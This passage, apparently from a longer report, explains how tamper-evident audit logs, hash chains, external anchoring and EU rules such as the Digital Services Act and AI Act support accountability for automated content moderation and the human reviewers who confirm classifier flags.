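Copying all of this into millions of entries would be wasteful. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log in which each event carries short identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment. Separate events record changes to the settings, such as a new prompt template or safety policy. People also write entries when they approve a model, waive a control or vouch for something, such as a licence.

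In one scenario, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators must reconstruct the model version, settings and approvals from configuration files and email threads. With the proposed log, they could look these up by date. On a moderation platform, the same design would record who approved the lower threshold in April and what evidence they cited, which would help an auditor distinguish a reviewer's mistake from a manager's decision.

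A platform that buys its scores from another company may be unable to run the old model. The checklist for logging under the EU's AI Act in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) therefore includes whether the log records calls to outside AI components, their outputs and the versions used.

A log could follow a proposed format for recording refusals by AI systems and still omit important information. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) has fields for the model, the policy, the risk score, the reason and a fingerprint of the prompt. The model, policy and score are optional, and there is no standard field for the threshold, although developers may add their own. The "human override" field records only whether a person was involved, so its value would be the same whether a reviewer confirmed or reversed the refusal. The document is an individual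 draft with no official standing, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

### What a stored rationale proves

If nobody has altered the entry, it proves that R-17's screen showed the label "violent threat" with "take care of" highlighted. An auditor can use this to judge whether the screen misled the reviewer. The entry doesn't prove that those words produced the score of 0.72, because the log records the rationale whether or not it is faithful. To check that, the auditor would need to run a deletion test.

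The log also can't show whether the rationale persuaded R-17. Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. The rationale appeared at 14:02:11 and the confirmation followed four seconds later, but a reviewer who ignored the rationale would have left the same record.

The system should save the rationale word for word when it appears. Some guards, such as LR-Guard, generate explanations on request, and a later version of the guard might explain the same flag differently. An auditor who read the new text would be judging R-17 by an explanation that was never shown on the screen.

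Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's raw reasoning out of their log because it varies between models and versions and may contain private or proprietary information, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to record it. The log does include any approval request shown to a person, and records who approved it and when. The same approach would work on a moderation platform, which needs to keep what the reviewer saw but not every word the guard generated.

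### How a hash chain exposes a change

Many logs have no protection against editing. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found that most agents like OpenClaw, which run on a user's own computer, keep their logs in a simple file that a person or program can overwrite. Moderation platforms may protect their logs better, but anyone who can overwrite such a file can change R-17's four seconds to 40 without leaving a trace in it.

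A hash chain makes this kind of change visible. The system computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is the function that produces fingerprints, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value. Real fingerprints are much longer than the invented ones below.

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
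|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comment 5512 scores 0.72, goes to review | start | a41c |
| 2 | R-17 confirms the flag after 4 seconds | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | System removes the comment | 7be0 | 19d3 |
| 4 | Author appeals | 19d3 | c85f |

Suppose a manager changes "4 seconds" in entry 2 to "40 seconds". An auditor who recomputes the fingerprint of entry 2 gets e27a instead of 7be0, which shows that the entry was changed.

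A more careful manager would also replace 7be0 with e27a in entry 2. But entry 3 still gives 7be0 as the previous fingerprint, so the two entries no longer match. Correcting entry 3 changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the one recorded in entry 4. To hide the change, the manager has to recompute the fingerprint of every entry from entry 2 to the end of the log.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small software library that builds and checks such a chain. They describe the extra computation as modest but report no measurements, so the library shows that the design works but not how it would perform on a busy platform.

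### What the chain misses

If the manager controls the log, they can recompute the whole chain, and the new chain will be consistent. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, writing a chained entry took about 48 microseconds, so rebuilding a million entries at that speed would take less than a minute. Signing each entry with a secret key wouldn't help if the manager also had the key.

An auditor also can't tell from the chain alone that its end is missing. If someone deletes entry 4, the appeal disappears but entries 1 to 3 still match. To notice the deletion, the auditor has to know from another source where the log should stop. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but replaying it only detects entries missing from the beginning or the middle.

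Bindschaedler and colleagues demonstrated both weaknesses. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. A plain hash chain detected 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the final event. The 90% reflects their choice of positions, since the chain would miss only one in 10,000 randomly placed edits. But someone trying to hide an incident that has just happened would target the end of the log. The chain detected none of the forks, in which someone keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people.

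False entries pass the check as well. If the dashboard wrongly records that R-17 opened the thread, the chain will protect the false record. The chain also cannot show an event that the system never logged. If an engineer removes a comment directly from the database, the log will have no entry for the removal.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that signing or chaining a log cannot reveal a violation that was never recorded, because the log looks the same whether or not the violation happened. It cites an experiment in which researchers left out or invented 28 events. A chained log kept by the software that ran the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. With so few cases, the result is better evidence for keeping a second record than for any particular detection rate.

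### Anchoring the log outside

Anchoring means regularly giving the latest fingerprint to someone outside the platform's control. Suppose the platform sends c85f to an outside auditor on the evening of the appeal. If a manager later rebuilds the chain, the auditor will see that entry 4's fingerprint no longer matches c85f. If someone deletes entry 4, the auditor will find no match for c85f in the log.

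The auditor receives only the fingerprint, so anchoring doesn't reveal any comments. Anchoring can't correct entries that were false from the start, and entries written since the last anchor can still be changed, which means up to a day's entries if the platform anchors once a day. Someone also has to notice if the anchors stop arriving, because a dishonest operator could delay them.

Sending a fingerprint for every entry would be cumbersome, so Bindschaedler and colleagues group entries into batches, usually of 100. The system combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The platform anchors only the final fingerprint. To prove that comment 5512 belongs to a batch of 100, the platform shows the auditor the comment's log record and seven other fingerprints, which are enough to recompute the final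 one.

In the tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork and raised no false alarms. Detecting a fork required comparing the second version with the anchored fingerprints. Most of the data was synthetic, and the detection results come from single runs.

| | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain, batches and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time per event | 20.3 µs | 48.2 µs | 47.6 µs |
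| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 477 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Edits and deletions detected | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Forks detected | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The results in *Agent Flight Recorder* show that the 48 microseconds and 512 bytes are totals, although its summary describes them as additions. Compared with a plain log, the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. These times are typical, but about one event in 100 took much longer, up to around 30 milliseconds, because the system was closing a batch and preparing the anchor.

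Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor the audit log to a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and nobody can easily rewrite. They estimate that anchoring once every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Both figures depend on assumed fees and an assumed currency price.

Anchoring a log of the roughly two million videos TikTok removes each day would cost about $46 a day at the lower price. The log would grow by about one gigabyte a day at 512 bytes per entry, though entries with full rationales would be larger. Both amounts would be small for a company of that size, even if the estimates are several times too low.

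A platform may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage that prevents rewriting is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed on one. They would use a blockchain only for disputes between parties with no such agreement. They did not test the alternatives, so their results show that anchoring is useful but not that a blockchain is the best place to do it.

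### Who writes the log, and what to count

Anchoring protects entries already in the log, so the platform also has to make sure events get recorded there. One safeguard is to separate the people and programs that act from those that can change the record. The dashboard could send entries to a logging service that accepts new ones but does not let anyone edit or delete them. Reviewers, their managers and the engineers who run the classifier would have no write access to the stored log. Pirch and colleagues similarly recommend restricted write access and storage that either allows only additions or makes tampering evident.

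The logging service should also record events at points that the system cannot bypass. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems with several AI agents, places independent recorders where an agent calls a model, uses a tool or sends a message. Each recorder numbers its entries. If the recorder for the comment-removal service has entries 4,417 and 4,419 but not 4,418, a reviewer can see that one is missing. This works only for monitored routes, so an engineer who deletes a comment directly from the database would leave no gap in the numbering.

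To detect removals missing from the log, the platform needs an independent record of its actions. Suppose the log contains 2,000 removals for a day, but the database that serves comments to users shows that 2,013 disappeared. At least 13 removals have no log entry. Comparing item numbers is better than comparing totals, because 13 missing entries and 13 invented ones would cancel out. A team that controls both the log and the database could alter both. Removal notices sent to users provide a further check, because the platform can't quietly delete them.

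Kamimura's draft applies a similar check to requests that an AI system receives:

attempts = refusals + completed outputs + errors

The system must log each attempt before any safety check begins, and each outcome must refer to exactly one attempt. If a chatbot logs 10,000 attempts, 580 refusals, 9,400 answers and 15 errors, five attempts have no logged outcome. They may still be in progress, or someone may have left their outcomes out of the log.

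Recording the attempt first makes it harder to log only the requests the system handled well. But the equation still balances if someone deletes an attempt together with its outcome, or if the system never logs the request at all. Kamimura acknowledges both gaps. An anchored batch with a fixed number of events can reveal a deletion, but detecting unlogged requests requires a count from outside the log, such as the number of requests that passed through the network.

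### Logs that lose entries under load

Entries can also disappear without anyone tampering. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a log of AI agents' actions. The log was complete when the system handled one action at a time, but records went missing when several programs wrote to it at once.

| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
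| 8 | 31.32% |

Jing fixed the problem by making the programs write one at a time and confirm that each entry had reached the disk. Losses then fell to zero in all five repetitions at each level, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The test also produced damaged lines, which the software skipped without warning when it read the log.

This was one researcher's software on one computer, and a well-designed database should not lose a tenth of its records. But a test with one user can't show that a log will be complete when hundreds of reviewers save decisions at the same moment. The log is most likely to lose entries during a crisis, when an auditor will most want them. Comparing the log with an independent count would reveal the losses, but a hash chain would not if it were computed only from the entries that reached the file.

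The platform also has to decide whether to remove a comment before or after it safely stores the log entry. If it removes the comment first and the computer crashes before storing the entry, the removal goes unrecorded. If it waits, a slow log delays the removal of threats. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies a related design in which the system issues a receipt for each recorded policy decision, showing how durably the decision is stored. A platform could use different settings for different harms, perhaps removing credible threats immediately but waiting for the log before removing spam.

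### Keeping records without exposing people

The full entry for comment 5512 contains an accusation against the author, a stranger's medical history and a measure of how carefully R-17 worked. Millions of such entries are valuable to thieves and tempting to misuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that a complete log is a valuable target and recommends protections including encrypting individual fields, limiting access to stated purposes and managing how long the data is kept.

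The log could store only a fingerprint of the comment instead of its text. Kamimura's draft takes this approach and forbids storing the original prompt. This protects users, but an auditor who has only a fingerprint can't judge whether a refusal was right unless the user supplies the text. Fingerprints also protect short texts poorly, because someone who suspects that a colleague wrote a particular sentence can compute its fingerprint and look for a match. Mixing a secret value into each fingerprint prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

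Bindschaedler and colleagues store the full content outside the chain, encrypted with a different key for each event. The chain holds fingerprints and basic details such as the time. An auditor investigating three comments out of 1,000 receives three keys and can't read the rest. The scheme depends on the platform releasing only those keys. The system derives all the event keys in a batch from one batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

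Encryption also lets the platform erase a comment without breaking the chain. If the platform destroys every copy of the key, nobody can read the comment, but its fingerprint stays in place and the chain can still be verified. Deleting only that comment's key isn't enough, because the system could derive it again from the batch key. The platform has to destroy or replace the batch key and make separate arrangements for any comments in the batch that it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European privacy law. Compliance may depend on whether someone can still link the remaining details to a person.

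Redacting data before it is logged can remove much of the risk. Ojewale and colleagues advise recording details about an event rather than raw text, and keeping sensitive content in a separate store with stricter access. They also warn against using logs as an excuse for monitoring workers. The log could identify reviewers only by codes such as R-17, while a separate team holds the matching names. An auditor could then check whether reviewers in general were rushing, without learning who they were. The system should also log every search and export, so that someone can later check who looked at what.

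Retention periods limit how long outsiders can reproduce a decision. A platform might keep the comment and thread for six months and the score, thresholds, versions and action for three years. After six months, an auditor could still count how many comments scored between 0.70 and 0.75 and how often reviewers confirmed them, but could no longer rerun the model or see that the man had left hospital. The platform therefore has to keep the content at least until the appeal period ends. It could also keep a small random sample for longer, under tighter access, so that auditors can investigate faults discovered late.

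## From a log to accountability

With a complete and anchored log, an auditor can establish that R-17 confirmed the flag on "Somebody ought to take care of him" after four seconds, without opening the thread. But this finding need not have any consequences. The platform may refuse to explain why the review was so short, and the auditor may have no power to compel an explanation.

### What a log lacks

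Accountability, as defined earlier, requires an actor to answer to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens calls this body a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. A log provides information about the actor's conduct, but it does not create a forum or oblige the actor to answer to one.

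Publishing the log would not be enough either. Bovens calls transparency an important prerequisite for accountability but not a form of it, because it doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. He also argues that the actor must face possible consequences, even if the forum never imposes any, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, many audit offices can expose waste but must rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible.

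The forum also needs a standard to judge by. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who says that accountability includes setting standards for both conduct and the reasons given for it. If the platform has never said when a reviewer must open the thread, an auditor can report that R-17 didn't open it but will struggle to say whether that was a failure.

### One wrongful removal, from notice to correction

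The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) creates several relationships of this kind. The European Commission enforces it against the largest platforms and search engines, those used by about 10% of the EU's population each month, and national authorities enforce it against the rest (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

If the comment's author lives in the EU, Article 17 of the Act requires the platform to send them a "clear and specific statement of reasons". According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the statement must give the restriction, the facts behind it, whether the platform used automated means, which rule the comment broke and why, and how to seek redress.

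On its own, the statement "Your comment broke our rules on violent threats" gives the commenter nothing specific to dispute. A better statement would add that the platform read "take care of" as a call to kill the man in the video, that a classifier flagged the comment and that a person confirmed the flag. The commenter could then reply that the man has just left hospital and point to the message that says so.

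The author first complains to the platform. Article 20 allows at least six months for this, free of charge, and forbids the platform from deciding complaints by automated means alone. The Act does not require a person to check the original removal, so the appeal may be the first time a human moderator reads the comment. If the complaint fails, the author can go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court.

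The right to appeal is of little use if users cannot submit evidence. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. With such a form, the author could not have mentioned the hospital, and a second reviewer might have repeated R-17's mistake. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made Meta's promised changes legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files.

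In the example, the second reviewer restores the comment. This corrects one decision but doesn't show how many similar comments the classifier misclassified, or whether R-17 was careless or had a target of 200 items an hour. Answering those questions requires a forum that can examine many decisions.

| What accountability needs | For this comment | For the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| A body entitled to ask | Appeal reviewer, dispute body or court | Independent auditor, national regulator or European Commission |
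| An actor obliged to answer | The platform | The platform |
| A standard | The platform's rule on threats, or national law | The Act's duties on reasons, complaints and risks |
| A consequence | The platform restores the comment | The platform changes its service or pays a fine |

### What the public database contains

Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database that the Commission manages. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary compared with transparency reports and audits, partly because researchers can analyse the raw data themselves. By 16 November 2026, the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements, according to Brandes.

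*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Every platform met the formal requirements, but most left out optional details that would have made the data more useful. A significant part of the data was also inconsistent, either internally or with the platforms' own transparency reports.

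*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024 and found little improvement. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in the optional fields. Platforms often gave "scope of platform service" as the reason for an action, a category broad enough to cover age limits, language, nudity and banned goods. That category's average share of statements was 42.68% in the first 100 days of the database and 41.04% in the last 100 days of the study.

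On 10 May 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements with impossible dates, in which it acted on content before the user published it. These were only about 0.1% of its statements that day, but their share could be much larger in a filtered subset of the data.

The entries on human involvement are more worrying. X reported purely manual moderation in 99% of its recent statements, but also a delay of zero days between publication and decision. Tessa and colleagues find this implausible because most of X's reported actions concerned synthetic media, which people can't easily detect at scale. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but none in the database. Outsiders therefore can't rely on these entries to learn whether a person took part in a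 decision.

Tessa and colleagues also used the database to check whether platforms moderated differently around the June 2024 European elections. They found no significant overall change, although the platforms had described special election measures in their risk reports. Either the measures had little effect on moderation, or the database was too vague to show the effect. The clearest exception was LinkedIn, which reported a surge of actions in September against election misinformation posted about 45 days earlier. The researchers could identify the surge because LinkedIn had used the specific category for elections.

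Better use of the existing fields would still leave gaps. Brandes proposes ten questions that a decision record should answer and finds that the database's 35 fields cover four of them fully, two partly and four not at all. For instance, no field records whether someone else could reproduce the decision. The public copy also has no field for how to challenge the decision, although the notice to the user must explain this.

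Brandes also examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked its work. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted copying the date of the decision into the field for the content's date so that it could upload the form. The sample is far too small to show how common these faults are, but it shows that platforms can fill a required field with a useless answer.

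For comment 5512, the database could show the rule, the facts relied on and whether automation played a part. It has no field for the score of 0.72, the threshold or R-17's four seconds. An outsider needs access to the platform's records to see those.

### Audits and enforcement in late 2026

Auditors can get that access. Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to respond to the auditor's recommendations. But Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that this year's risk reports and audits assess how companies deal with the risks named in the Act, not whether they are keeping users safe. In principle, a platform could satisfy an auditor that it has a complaints system even if its reviewers accept most wrong flags.

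Auditors sometimes reach negative conclusions about the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce age verification for all visitors. In Bovens's terms, the auditor questioned the company and passed judgement, but the company has not yet changed its conduct in response.

The Commission can impose stronger consequences, including fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the fine was for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers. The fine was not for wrongful removals.

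The Commission did not publish its decision, which became public only when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, reports that when his organisation asked why, the Commission replied that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. Secrecy may help investigators obtain documents, but it makes it harder for the public to judge the Commission's work and for other platforms to learn what standard they must meet.

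A newer case shows how a company can record a problem for years without solving it. On 3 December 2026, the Commission said in preliminary findings that Meta had identified scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram, while the risk stayed largely the same. Meta rejects the findings. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that the company says it removed over 159 million such ads in 2025, 92% of them before any user reported them. That percentage doesn't settle the dispute, because it counts only ads that Meta removed.

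In August 2026, the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, according to Peers. The duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, so designating ChatGPT as a search engine does not by itself entitle its users to a statement of reasons when a guard model blocks a prompt. National authorities have been slow to start enforcing the Act. *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude* (Scott, 2026) reports that Poland, the Czech Republic and France were among the countries that delayed giving their regulators the necessary powers. A review of the whole Act is due in 2027.

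### Whether the AI Act reaches content moderation

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on logs and human oversight, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much.

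Knowing that an AI can be wrong helps people only modestly in resisting its mistakes. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, warnings about AI errors removed only part of the harm from wrong advice, and the students Skitka studied followed wrong directives even though they knew the aid could fail. Article 14 sets no test of whether overseers catch mistakes.

Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. A platform that removes a comment therefore has no duty under these articles to log the score or guard against automation bias. The person who wrote the comment also cannot use the Act's right to an explanation of an AI system's role, because, as Brandes notes, that right is limited to certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

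However, the list includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If a platform used AI to evaluate R-17 from logged review times, that system could be high-risk even though the one that flagged the comment is not.

Companies also have more time to prepare. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

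### Making reviewers answerable

Both laws place their main duties on companies, but a company can also tell its reviewers that they will have to justify their decisions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether this reduces errors in a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit.

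If this is also true of moderation, holding reviewers accountable for speed may make reviews faster without reducing the number of system mistakes that reviewers accept. A platform would do better to have reviewers explain a sample of their decisions, including some in which they agreed with the system.

Experienced operators may respond differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in airline-style cockpits where the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors.

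The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and they had not randomly assigned pilots to feel accountable, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel that way. Pilots may also already consider themselves responsible for a flight, in which case an experimenter's demand would add little. A moderator who has made thousands of decisions without hearing about any of them again may feel less responsible to begin with.

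The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that were absent. This is a good reason to check a person's account against a record made at the time. Six months after the removal, R-17 might sincerely remember reading the thread and finding nothing about a hospital. The log entry "thread not opened" would show that this memory was wrong, if the dashboard had recorded it correctly.

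### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, who had little control over it. She compares this human operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

R-17 could easily end up in this position. The platform could cite the four seconds, dismiss R-17 and tell the public it had dealt with the problem, while keeping the same classifier, screen and target of 200 items an hour. A detailed log would make this easier if it recorded what reviewers did but not what managers demanded of them.

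One reply is that reviewers have some control and should answer for how they use it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that following a system without consulting readily accessible evidence may be negligent. But they don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. They mention reports that Israeli military analysts approved AI-generated targets after only a few seconds, and they consider this a wrongful use of the system to the extent that the analysts had no time to check.

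To apply this distinction to R-17, an auditor needs to know how much time R-17 had. If reading the thread takes 90 seconds and the target allows 18 seconds per item, the manager who set the target bears much of the responsibility. If R-17 had five minutes and no queue, R-17 seems more responsible for the failure. The log should therefore record targets, queue lengths and staffing next to each decision. These records only partly answer Elish's objection, because the platform still chooses what to record and whom to discipline.

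In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would let the public review that case before the agency goes ahead.

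Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County often noticed when scores were too low, which is evidence against a sweeping version of this criticism. But they had time, their own information and access to the original records. A moderator with 18 seconds might not do as well, so the case supports Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement.

A platform could also reply that without reviewers it would still use the classifier and remove more comments automatically. This is a fair defence of keeping reviewers, but the platform still can't cite them as proof that its removals are accurate. Green's criticism applies less to appeals, where the reviewer can consider new evidence from the author. The hospital message could change the outcome on appeal even if the first review was worthless.

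### Signs of nominal review in a log

Review is nominal when a person formally approves decisions but has almost no influence on them. A log can help reveal this through review times, override rates and appeal reversals.

The Commission has already used review time as evidence. According to Fabbri, the Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a "verified" badge, and judged this too short to verify someone's identity. The case concerned identity checks, so it doesn't set a minimum time for judging a comment. A reviewer can recognise an obvious slur in three seconds, while a long video may take many minutes.

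Average review times can hide items that a reviewer barely looked at. If a reviewer spends four seconds on half the items and 32 seconds on the other half, the average is 18 seconds, the same as for someone who spends 18 seconds on every item. An auditor should therefore compare the times for similar items and check whether each was long enough to read the material. If reviewers know that auditors look for short times, they can leave each item open while they do something else.

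A low override rate can mean that reviewers approve everything or that the classifier is rarely wrong. The rate is also a poor measure of skill. In the earlier example with 100 outputs, the perfect reviewer and the random one each rejected 20. If managers set a minimum rate, reviewers can meet it by rejecting flags at random.

Override rates are more useful when compared across scores. If the scores are informative, attentive reviewers should reject a larger share of flags scored 0.4 than of flags scored 0.9. Similar rates at both levels would suggest that reviewers are not reading the items or that the scores are meaningless. A difference is reassuring only if the dashboard hides the score, because reviewers who can see it could produce the same pattern without reading the items.

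Appeal reversals reflect a second opinion, but only on decisions that someone appeals. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 200 of the people whose comments were wrongly removed appeal and the platform restores 150 comments, it reverses 1.5% of its removals, although 10% were wrong. A more tedious appeal form could halve the number of appeals and lower the reversal rate to 0.75% without improving any decisions. Meta's new text box might raise the rate, because appeal reviewers will see evidence that users previously could not submit. A regulator that treated this increase as a decline in quality would penalise Meta for improving its appeals process.

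Appeals can also be nominal. If the appeal reviewer sees the first decision and usually repeats it, a low reversal rate shows only that the two reviewers agree.

People can also falsify the records behind all three measures. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. Outside anchoring would expose such changes to entries already anchored, but it would not expose a reviewer who briefly opens every thread so that the log records "thread opened".

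An auditor can test what the measures suggest by adding items known to be wrongly flagged to the queue. A reviewer who rejects nearly all of these flags in four seconds each is probably just fast, while one who takes 40 seconds, opens every thread and still confirms most of them is providing nominal review, however diligent it looks in the log. The auditor could then ask the platform to explain its reviewers' accuracy on these items. Accuracy is much closer than review time to what Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's more careful participants had to answer for.
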